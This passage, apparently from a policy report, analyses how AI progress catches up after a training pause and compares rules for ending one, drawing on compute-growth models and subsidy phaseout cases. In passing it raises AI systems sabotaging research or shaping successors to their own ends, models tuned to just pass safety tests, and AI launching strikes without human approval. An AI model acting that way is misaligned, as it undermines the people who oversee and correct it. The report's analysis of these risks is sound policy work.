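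The formula has errors in both directions. Gan's lab does no research on stronger models during the pause, so the formula leaves out any better algorithms the lab could find under a training cap. The formula also assumes that the stock of compute grows on schedule whatever the government does, and that the lab puts half of its chips back into research on the first day.

### When catching up lowers the risk

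Most supporters of a pause expect it to make AI safer because safety researchers would use the extra time. Gan finds that an early pause could lower the risk slightly even if safety research achieved nothing.

The model divides the risk of losing control of AI into two parts. The first builds up each month that an AI system exists, and builds up faster for more capable systems. The second comes with each gain in capability and depends on the size of the gain, not on how fast the lab makes it. The AI Futures Project also judged that the total risk at full speed is 75%, with each part contributing half.

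Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%. The lab spends the year with its weakest model, which adds little danger. It then progresses faster, so it spends less time at each of the stronger, more dangerous levels. In cumulative hazard, where a 75% risk corresponds to 1.39, the pause adds 0.028 and the faster progress afterward subtracts 0.201.

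A later pause does worse because the lab holds a more dangerous model during the year-long pause. Any 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the early pause lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, but pauses lower the risk if they start before month 30.

These results assume that faster progress does not make each gain in capability more dangerous. It might, for instance because testers have less time with each model, and Gan names this as the worry behind the overhang argument. In Gan's scenario, the danger from gains adds up to 0.69, and the early pause saves a net 0.17. That saving would vanish if each gain became about 25% more dangerous on average, and a larger increase would reverse the result. After the pause, the lab gains capability 35% to 100% faster than it would have without one.

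The reduction in risk is also smaller if AI is less dangerous. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. At a full-speed risk of 10%, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 1.2 percentage points.

Safety research makes a much larger difference if it works. Gan sets its productivity so that a safety regime proposed by the AI Futures Project cuts the risk to 40%, the project's own guess. Under that assumption, a lab that moves its research chips to safety work for the 12-month pause and then develops at its original pace faces a risk of 15%.

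The lab can keep to that pace with far fewer of its chips. After a year, an eighth of its compute does as much research as half did before, and the rest can serve customers or continue the safety work. But a lab would be unlikely to choose this on its own, because it would finish at month 30, while a rival that used half of its enlarged stock of chips for research would finish at month 23.2.

The loss to customers depends on how much of the spare compute goes to safety. Gan's most cautious plan puts all compute into safety for a year and all spare compute after that. It holds the risk to 8% even if safety research is about 30% less productive than assumed, but customers get no service for 30 months. If research is as productive as assumed, the plan that keeps the monthly danger below Gan's limit with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety work. It also leaves a risk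 of 8%. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service, but about half the value of the first two years.

### Why an agreement could fail early

Growing compute also weakens a pause while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. If the leader alone stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs about 12 months to catch up.

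If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but the follower's compute keeps growing. A secret program by the follower would take 12 months to catch up if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, with no visible sign of the change.

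Gan asks how long both countries would still find the agreement worth its cost. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly and succeeds gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Inspectors discover a secret program at a hazard rate of m per month. If the other country has w months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and the two countries then race. Cheating does not pay if

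(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can't exceed 0.056. The response time w must therefore be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, so an agreement planned for 36 months would lose its support about halfway through.

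| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

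The dates are only as reliable as the payoffs, which Gan invented for illustration. When Gan instead uses the scenario's own risks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader's threat to restart is not credible, because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat.

The example also treats being overtaken as a defeat, although in the model a leader that restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the final milestone first because its research is much faster. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful for something else, such as a cyberattack. Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret program in time.

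The shrinking response time is less sensitive to these choices because it follows from compute growth alone. As the response time shrinks, the hazard rate of the pause ending could rise. In the earlier example, a company that did not know the hazard rate had reason to expect a longer pause after each quiet month, and so to put off specialized clusters. A company that expected the agreement to weaken would instead order them late in the pause, and the new compute would shorten the response time further.

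A cap in a single country could also end suddenly if a rival was about to take the lead or if a court found the cap illegal, a possibility AI Impacts points out.

### Davidson's dry tinder

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, describes the fastest catch-up in this literature. It critiques Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, by considering what would happen if the agreement collapsed after years of building compute. Davidson worries about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better systems improve it faster, and so on.

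Plan A holds software back from about 2030 but lets compute grow about fivefold a year until 2033, a roughly 100-fold increase. Compute then grows another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster and take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster than in 2030 and take less than a day.

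The result depends heavily on both inputs. Under Gan's square root, ten times the compute makes research only about three times faster, so the explosion in 2033 would be ten times faster than without the pause and take about five weeks. If compute also grew only 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, the stock would be 16 times larger in 2033 and the explosion would take about three months, still four times faster than without the pause.

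Davidson adds a software overhang. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden methods at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for an intelligence explosion would also grow through the 2030s, and each might move first for fear that another would.

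How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an uncontrolled explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly have been fatal, a faster one is hardly worse. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk was about 10%, the agreement could create a new danger. Davidson still sympathizes with Plan A, but its main defense against a collapse is a threat by each side to destroy the other's data centers, and he doubts that either would carry it out.

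Davidson leans towards stopping the construction of chip factories and data centers and letting software improve slowly, which would leave much less for a defector to exploit. But new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and companies would have to build stronger AI from small models whose reasoning is hard to read instead of large ones that reason in plain text. He favors starting this way because governments can add compute later if software proves too risky, but would find it very hard to destroy factories and data centers they had already built.

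### What would slow a catch-up

Gan and Davidson both assume that compute keeps growing during a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues, as Heninger does, that this growth would slow because a pause would reduce demand for chips. It adds that many of the remaining steps must happen in order, so labs might need almost as long to complete them after a pause as they would have without one.

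A commenter on the essay drew the opposite conclusion. If Nvidia released three new generations of its gaming cards during a three-year pause, each four times as fast as the last, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute at the end. But new generations have come about every two years, so three years would bring one or two, and a dollar would buy 4 to 16 times as much. The fourfold speedup is also for running models, not training them.

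Companies that do not train frontier models would support demand for chips during a training cap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and these companies use most of it. Some of them presumably buy chips because they expect stronger models, so they might buy fewer if nobody could train one. A lab that had bought too few chips during the pause could also rent theirs instead of waiting for new data centers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may raise their share of the total quickly in the next few years.

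Chips that serve customers can't train a model at the same time, so a lab that switched everything to inference during a pause would have to turn customers away before it could resume research at full scale. In Gan's example of a 12-month pause, halving the compute available for research lengthens the catch-up from 11.2 months to 14.4. The effect is the same whether fewer chips arrived or the lab kept serving customers. The lab would fall back to the old rate only if it left seven-eighths of its chips on other work or its chip stock stopped growing altogether.

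Inference could also use up part of the overhang before the pause ended. A reader of the AI Impacts post estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. By that estimate, the chips used to train GPT-4 could run more than a thousand copies of it. During a training cap, companies could run existing models for longer and in larger groups, and the public would get some of the improvement early.

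Construction times limit companies that put off their orders. In an analysis based on figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long each step takes from planning to use:

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
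| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Companies in a hurry can build faster. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

Like the supplier limits described earlier, these times matter much more after a construction moratorium than after a long training cap. Labs can also expand training faster than their total compute by giving training a larger share of it. Epoch AI expected this to let labs keep increasing the compute in their largest runs fivefold a year for one or two more years. A lab just out of a pause could do the same.

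Funding might limit the growth of compute more than construction does. Epoch AI argues that investors won't fund a 1,000-fold increase at once, and would rather fund a tenfold increase, see what the new models earn, and then decide about the next one. A training cap interrupts this process because nobody learns whether a larger model pays for itself. Investors might therefore hold back money for specialized clusters, which companies already have reason to put off, and the first runs after the pause would use hardware that customers had already paid for.

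The time needed for experiments may be the firmest limit on how fast a lab can catch up. In Gan's formula and Davidson's arithmetic, research speeds up without limit as compute grows. But a lab has to train a model, test it and study the results before it can plan the next one, and some of that takes time however many chips it has. Suppose the 18 months of work involve six generations of models and each takes at least two months, so the lab needs at least a year. After a 12-month pause, this minimum barely matters because the formula already gives 11.2 months. After a 36-month pause, it lengthens the catch-up from 3.6 months to 12.

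The figures of six generations and two months are guesses, and AI researchers that work around the clock might shorten the cycle. A software explosion might also need few large training runs, if the AI systems could test most improvements on small models. Davidson's two weeks would require both testing and training to take only days.

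## Rules for ending a pause without a rush

How fast AI catches up after a pause depends on how much compute labs hold when it ends and how soon they can legally use it. Governments can influence both by limiting how much compute labs accumulate during the pause and letting them use it only gradually afterward.

A ceiling on training compute can also end when nobody has planned for it. According to AI Impacts, this could happen if a law expires, a condition is met, a government changes its mind after a rival's breakthrough, or a court strikes the rule down. AI Impacts advises governments to think about what comes after a ceiling. It prefers a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of training runs to a ceiling that simply ends.

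The table compares five ways to end a pause. Its entries are predictions based on the theory and cases already described, because no government has tried any of these rules on frontier training.

| How the pause ends | Who stockpiles | Who rushes | Who lobbies to prolong it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nearly every lab | Every lab that is ready, on the first day | Trailing labs and safety groups, in the last months |
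| Rising compute limit | Labs that want to train at each new limit | Few labs, unless the limit rises in large steps | Trailing labs, which want a slower rise |
| Safety conditions | Labs that expect the tests to go well | Labs that pass first | Labs that expect to fail |
| Permits or auctions | Rich labs, and anyone who can hold a cheap place in a queue | Applicants, if permits are first come, first served | Labs at the back of the queue |
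| Uncertain date | Labs that can use the chips for inference | Labs with full data centers, after some months of planning | Trailing labs and safety groups, throughout the pause |

### Dates, conditions, permits and surprises

A fixed end date gives every lab the same deadline for getting ready. Once a credible date is less than a year away, the chance that the pause ends within a year is close to 100%. That is well above every break-even chance in the earlier cluster example, so labs would have their clusters and plans in place on the last day. Landlords, lenders and utilities can also sign contracts around a fixed date, which avoids the kind of standstill that delayed wind farms while Congress hesitated.

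Everyone would also know when to lobby. AI Impacts notes that a cap on training compute erodes the leading labs' head start. Labs below the cap can keep scaling until they reach it, so a trailing lab has a commercial reason to ask for the cap to last another year.

The most developed proposal for ending a pause on safety conditions is *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under their scheme, a lab stops training and deploying a model if tests find sufficiently dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing biological weapons. Other labs then stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have analyzed the danger, put safeguards in place and reached a safety threshold. The threshold for resuming might be higher than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. A gap between the two would also keep the industry from stopping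 and restarting every few months because a model scored close to a single threshold.

Someone has to decide when the threshold has been reached. If each lab decides for itself, Alaga and Schuett expect the others to want to resume before the lab whose model caused the pause. A vote among the labs might break antitrust law. An auditor, an industry body or a regulator could decide instead, but labs would pressure any of them. Tests also lose some of their value when they become targets, because a lab can tune a model, on purpose or not, so that it just passes. Alaga and Schuett add that a trailing lab might want to trigger a pause to catch up. For the same reason, it might be in no hurry to pass the tests that would end one.

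Whether this rule produces a surge depends on whether labs are cleared together or separately. If one finding lets the whole industry resume, the pause ends for every lab on the same day, and labs that follow the testing can anticipate it. If each lab has to clear its own models, restarts will probably spread over months, but the first lab to pass gets a lead. Officials can also declare a condition met when it suits them, as the Texas governor did when he unfroze data-center permits before the audit findings were out.

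A regulator could instead let labs restart one at a time. If it hands out permits first come, first served, labs will rush to the front of the queue, and if the total is limited they will claim permits earlier than they need them, as in Bartolini's model. In an auction, labs would pay for early slots instead of rushing for them. Suppose five identical labs are ready, the regulator allows one start a month, and a run is worth 100 if it starts in the first month and 10 less for each month of delay. The first slot is then worth 40 more than the last, and labs in a queue would spend money on lawyers, early filings and idle clusters to get it. In an auction they would bid about 40 for the first slot, then 30, 20, 10 and nothing for the last. Each lab would gain 60 whichever slot it got, and the government would collect 100.

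The month between starts would also give inspectors time to study one model before the next lab began. But a rich lab might buy several slots to keep its rivals out, so the regulator would have to limit each company to one. If a month's head start in AI turned out to be worth far more than 10, the government would be selling the lead to the highest bidder. Approval can also become a bottleneck, as it did for Chinese companies waiting to list their shares.

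Governments could try to prevent preparation by keeping the end date secret or leaving it to chance. Uncertainty reduces some runs, as Maoz and Ruble found for uncertain cost increases. But at the break-even probabilities given earlier, a lab that thought an early end unlikely would put off specialized clusters and training-only plans while still buying chips. An uncertain date would delay the first large training runs by as long as labs need to plan them, and leave most of the overhang in place.

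Uncertainty also discourages investment that would make a restart safer. A testing agency cannot hire inspectors for a date it does not know, and a power company will hesitate to build a plant for customers who may never need it. Even if the date is secret, some people will learn it before others. In 1961 Soviet bomb designers had about seven weeks' notice that testing would resume, and the American laboratories had none.

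### A limit that rises

A gradually rising limit avoids making training runs of every size legal on the same day. Suppose the size of the largest training run has been growing fourfold a year, and a government freezes it at its current level for one year. By the end of that year, the old trend would have reached four times the frozen size. If the freeze simply ends, developers can legally make that fourfold jump on the first day.

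Now suppose the limit starts at the frozen size and grows eightfold a year. After t years it has reached 8^t times the frozen size, and the old trend has reached 4 × 4^t. The two meet when

8^t = 4 × 4^t

which gives

t = ln 4/(ln 8 − ln 4) = 2 years

When the limit catches up with the trend, both are 64 times the frozen size. After a pause of D years, a limit that grows by a factor G a year takes D × ln g/(ln G − ln g) years to catch up with a trend that grows by a factor g a year.

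| Growth of the limit | Time for the limit to double | Back on trend after a one-year pause | Back on trend after a three-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 6 months | Never | Never |
| Fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 6.2 years | 18.6 years |
| Eightfold a year | 4 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Sixteenfold a year | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| No limit | – | At once | At once |

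Any limit that returns to the old trend has to rise faster than the trend did. Safety researchers then get less time with each generation of models than they had before the pause. In the eightfold case, they get four months per doubling instead of six. A government that wants to keep the old pace has to accept staying a year behind that trend permanently.

Labs might not be able to increase their compute as fast as the limit allows. If the compute available for their largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, about the recent growth in chip sales, an eightfold limit would catch up with it in nine or ten months and no longer constrain them. But if better algorithms developed during the freeze tripled training efficiency, the first run afterwards could produce a much stronger model with the same compute, so a cautious regulator would start the limit below the frozen size.

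Repeal is a bigger problem. When the freeze ends, the old trend is four times the limit. A year into the eightfold schedule, it is still twice the limit, so a court that struck down the schedule that day would allow a twofold jump. A gradual rule shrinks the possible jump each month but does not remove it until the limit catches up with the old trend.

Labs would also choose when to start within the schedule. Suppose that doubling the compute in a run makes the model 20% more valuable, and that each month of delay reduces its value by 5%. If the limit rises eightfold once a year, a lab would delay a run by up to ten months to use the next increase, because the extra compute would make the model 73% more valuable, enough to outweigh the delay. Starts would bunch just after each increase. If the limit rises 19% each month, most labs would still wait for the next increase, but never for more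 than a month, so the bunches would be small and close together. If the limit rises smoothly at the same rate, no lab would wait, because the extra compute from a month's delay would add 4.7% to the model's value, less than the 5% lost by waiting.

With the same numbers, a limit that grew more than about tenfold a year would always make waiting worthwhile. The table's sixteenfold schedule would therefore encourage labs to postpone their largest runs until they could use all their chips, recreating the surge it was meant to prevent. The 20% and the 5% are guesses, and a lab with spare chips could train once now and again later. Still, a regulator would need estimates of both figures before it could pick a safe growth rate for the limit.

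### What happened when governments cut subsidies in steps

Falling subsidies create the opposite incentive to a rising limit, because buyers gain by acting just before a cut, while labs would gain by acting just after an increase. In both cases, the question is how large a step has to be before people change their plans.

Congress tried to end the wind credit gradually. Projects that started construction in 2016 qualified for the full amount, and the amount fell by 20 percentage points a year, to 40% for projects started in 2019, according to EIA's *U.S. wind energy production tax credit extended through 2021* (2021). Spending 5% of a project's cost still counted as starting construction, and developers then had four calendar years to finish.

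Developers used this safe harbor to stockpile. By Wood Mackenzie's count, they qualified more than 55 gigawatts of turbine equipment in 2016 and 2017, about four years of installations at the record pace of 2012. In 2018, with the credit down to 60%, they qualified only 6.6 gigawatts. The first steps set off a rush of purchases, and projects started in 2016 had to be running by the end of 2020.

Completions then bunched at the end of the window. EIA's *Tax credit phaseout encourages more wind power plants to be added* (2019) reported that developers had scheduled 44.7% of that year's new capacity for December. In 2020 the industry installed a record 14.2 gigawatts, which EIA attributed mainly to the approaching loss of the full credit. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts, but some probably delayed work because the tax authority had given projects started in 2016 and 2017 an extra year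 during the pandemic.

The slump afterwards was milder than earlier ones. Installations were 13.4 gigawatts in 2021 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Land-Based Wind Market Report*, 2022) and 8.5 gigawatts in 2022 (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Land-Based Wind Market Report*, 2023). They fell 40% over two years, compared with 92% in one year after the 2012 deadline. The laboratory attributes the fall to supply problems, higher interest rates and slow grid connections as well as the smaller credit, so the credit caused only part of it. The steps and the four-year window spread the rush out but did not prevent it.

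The California Solar Initiative paid households a rebate that started at $2.50 per watt in 2007 and had fallen to about $0.20 by 2012. The rebate dropped a step whenever a utility's customers had installed a set amount of solar power. Officials did not announce the dates of the drops, but a public website tracked how much capacity was left at each level, so buyers could guess when the next drop would come. Hughes and Podolefsky (2013), in *Getting Green with Solar Subsidies*, found that installations rose sharply in the weeks before each drop.

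Households hurried to buy before the cuts to save fairly small sums. The first cut was $0.30 per watt, or about $1,400 on an average system that cost roughly $37,000. In *Strike while the rebate is hot*, Reeves and Rai (2018) surveyed 194 households that had bought close to one of eight cuts, to compare those who had brought their purchase forward with those who bought just after a cut. The program's effect went beyond the spikes in purchases before cuts. When Hughes and Podolefsky left out the 12 weeks on either side of every cut, a rebate $0.10 higher was still associated with about 12% more installations.

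Belgium's Flanders region cut its support for household solar panels in steps, typically announcing the dates a few months ahead. The program guaranteed households a price for each megawatt-hour their panels produced, on top of the savings on their electricity bills. The guarantee fell from €450 for 20 years in 2006 to €90 for 10 years by the end of 2012, and each cut applied only to new buyers. *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption* (De Groote and Verboven, 2018) shows that the number of new systems peaked just before the cut of January 2010, fell back, then climbed gradually to another peak before the cut of January 2011. The pattern repeated several times until early 2013, so dividing one large cut into many produced many spikes.

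### Small steps or a slope

None of these programs tried a continuous decline, and Maoz and Ruble leave out a subsidy that falls continuously from the day it starts because they consider it unrealistic. They suggest that governments might prefer several small cuts to a large one, because large changes are more disruptive. Prices in California and Flanders give a rough idea of what a continuous decline would have done.

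In California, the average price of a system fell from about $10 to $6 per watt between 2007 and late 2012, or nearly 6 cents a month. The rebate fell by $2.30 per watt over the same period, or a little over 3 cents a month. The first cut lowered the rebate by 30 cents overnight, as much as a buyer would have saved by waiting five months for prices to fall, so hurrying made sense. If the rebate had instead dropped by 3 cents every month, a buyer who waited a month would have lost 3 cents and gained almost 6, so the falling rebate would have given hardly anyone a reason to hurry.

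In Flanders, by contrast, even a perfectly smooth cut over the same period would have removed only the spikes, and buyers would still have rushed. The guaranteed payments on a medium-sized system were worth about €20,000 in today's money until January 2010 and almost nothing three years later, a loss of roughly €560 a month. System prices were falling by only about €300 a month, so buyers would have gained by hurrying in every month of the program.

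These are averages over several years, and installers probably set their prices partly by the size of the rebate. They suggest that small steps help only if the whole schedule is slow enough. How slow it must be depends on how fast people gain or lose by waiting, for reasons other than the schedule. The same reasoning gave the tenfold threshold for a rising compute limit. A regulator that took small steps too quickly would still get a rush, spread over a longer time.

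### Renewals and broken promises

The wind credit also shows how extensions can make a schedule less credible. Under the law in force in 2019, projects that started after that December would get nothing. Congress then allowed 60% of the full credit for projects started in 2020, and in the last days of 2020 it extended that rate to projects started in 2021. A developer that had hurried to start in 2019 qualified for only 40% and would have received a larger credit by waiting.

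Labs would learn a similar lesson from repeated renewals of a pause. Suppose a lab thinks its government is equally likely to be one that always keeps to its end dates or one that renews 70% of the time. The lab puts the chance that the pause will end on schedule at 65%, above the 60% that justified a specialized cluster in the earlier example. After a single renewal, it knows its government is the second kind, and the chance drops to 30%. The lab cancels the cluster but keeps buying chips. If the government then unexpectedly lets the pause end, labs have large stocks of chips, poor plans and little recent experience of large training runs.

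Repeatedly moving the end date removes the main benefit of having one, though a government that wants labs to hold back might see the uncertainty as an advantage. Nobody signs a ten-year power contract based on an end date that has already moved twice. The government's other promises also lose credibility, including a promise to keep raising the limit. If labs doubt that the next increase will come, they will use each one as if it were the last, which brings back the first-come rush.

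Flemish households seem to have had doubts of this sort. De Groote and Verboven estimate that they would pay only about 50 cents up front for a euro of future benefits, even after those benefits were discounted at a normal interest rate. The reason may have been impatience or mistrust of the government's commitment to pay, which can't be separated using the data. Mistrust would have been partly justified, because in 2015 the network operators began charging solar panel owners €92 a year per kilowatt for access to the grid, which had been free, partly to cover the cost of the subsidies.

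A schedule can still leave room for new evidence. If the law states in advance which test results would slow the rise in the limit, and by how much, labs can plan for a delay. If the legislature instead decides afresh each year, labs can't plan this way and have a reason to lobby.

### Limiting what labs accumulate

Every release rule is easier to run if less compute is waiting to be used for training. The strict pause described at the start leaves labs free to keep buying chips. The AI Futures Project treats that pause as a stopgap and proposes three ways to let training resume under restrictions. It would start with the simplest and move to harder ones as regulators gained experience.

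One proposed rule would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models stronger. The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell safety research from other research, and the company always knows more than the auditor. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with few exceptions. A company that used that share for ordinary research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

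Publication would lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real models. The project would therefore begin with a share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise that share once the rules worked. Publishing would also help foreign labs, which a domestic rule does not bind.

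Limits set as shares of compute also loosen as a lab's total compute grows. Suppose a lab used half its compute to develop stronger models before the rule, and now has 5% plus the equivalent of another 5% that leaks from its safety work, as the project assumes. With a fifth of its former research compute, the lab would work at about 45% of its former speed under Gan's square-root relation. But if its total compute doubles every nine months, it is back to 71% after a year and passes its old speed after about 21 months, without breaking any rule. Regulators would have to shrink the free share every year or set it as an absolute amount. The project does propose that they measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares to match.

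Another option is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would then have to release each model to the public, or leave it unused, before using it to build a successor. The rule would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends. It slows progress more when AI is already speeding up research, whereas fixed compute shares add most of their extra time at lower capability levels, where the danger is smaller. Auditors would have to judge whether each use of a model counted as AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do. The overhang would still matter, because a company with an enormous stock of chips could run many copies of a nine-month-old model.

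The project's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government might allow about 1% a month. With three companies at that level, the combined chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months. The project calls this "enormously high" and compares it with aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Companies could advance quickly when they could show it was safe, and they would have a reason to choose safer designs that use more compute, since those would lower their risk scores. But the scores would be judgments. A company could try to sway them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a firm it disliked. Compute shares apply equally to every company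 and leave less room for either kind of abuse.

### Limiting chips first

Shares control how labs use chips, while a cap on chip production or data-center construction controls how many chips there are. In his Forethought critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson argues for starting with the cap and letting software improve slowly. His reasoning matches Pindyck's widget factory example, in which, if two paths look about equally good and only one is hard to reverse, it makes sense to take the other first and learn. Here, building up chips is the path that is hard to reverse.

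Suppose that a hardware start can't be reversed, that staying permanently on the wrong path causes 10 units of harm, and that switching from software to hardware causes 2 because new data centers take time to build. If each path is equally likely to be right, the expected harm is 1 unit from starting with software and 5 from starting with hardware. Hardware is the better start only if its chance of being right exceeds 83%.

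The reply is that scaling by compute is probably safer, because large models can reason in text that people can read. Davidson concedes much of this, but argues that humanity will eventually have to learn to align less readable systems, so it may as well use the readable AI of the day to help. Under Plan A, much stronger readable AI would do that work, but the stock of compute would also be growing, which could speed up any breakdown.

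The example also assumes that governments can reverse a start with software, which is only partly true. A government can't recall an algorithm once it has leaked to a secret project. Davidson suggests better security, a preference for algorithms that work only at large scale, and software so closely fitted to approved chips that it runs badly on others. If these measures failed, the wrong start would do about as much harm on either path, and the case for starting with software would mostly disappear. He is unsure which path is safer overall and bases his argument on what governments would learn in the meantime.

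A cap on chips also restricts companies that do not train frontier models, which use most of the world's AI compute. It needs an exit rule too, because chip factories that stayed open at low output could fill orders quickly when the cap ended. The surge would then move from training runs to chip orders and arrive about a year later.

### Threatening to destroy the compute

If governments let compute grow, they need some way to stop a country from using it. Plan A relies on *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each side can destroy the other's data centers if the other breaks the agreement. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. The AI Futures Project considers such a threat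 less important for a domestic pause, which would be shorter and let less compute build up.

Davidson's first doubt, in the Forethought piece, is that inspectors who need several days to notice a software explosion may be too late if it takes two weeks or less. The cheating country could copy its new models and methods elsewhere before the missiles arrived, then rebuild from a better starting point. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips or sent troops to guard the sites. Davidson would ban each country's forces from the area around its own data centers and program AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for holes in the inspection system.

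The arrangement would be harder to run with more countries. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to sit within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then depend on China to destroy some of Europe's compute, and China and Europe could cheat together.

Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centers. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that expects retaliation does not strike first. Here, fear of retaliation would protect the cheater. If the United States broke the agreement, China would know that destroying American data centers meant losing its own. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and the United States would respond by destroying China's. By then, chip factories and robots would make up most of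 both economies.

A strike would not improve China's position in the race. In Plan A's 2040, the United States holds 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Each country also stores some chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the agreement. The United States therefore has 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. If each country destroyed the other's remaining chips, China would fall from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it. China would have a reason to strike only if its leaders still believed that a fast intelligence explosion would probably end in disaster for everyone, and later leaders might not believe that.

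Davidson's possible fix is to let reliable AI systems launch the strikes without human approval as the overhang grows. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm would then be as destructive as a real violation. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in a decade is close to 10%.
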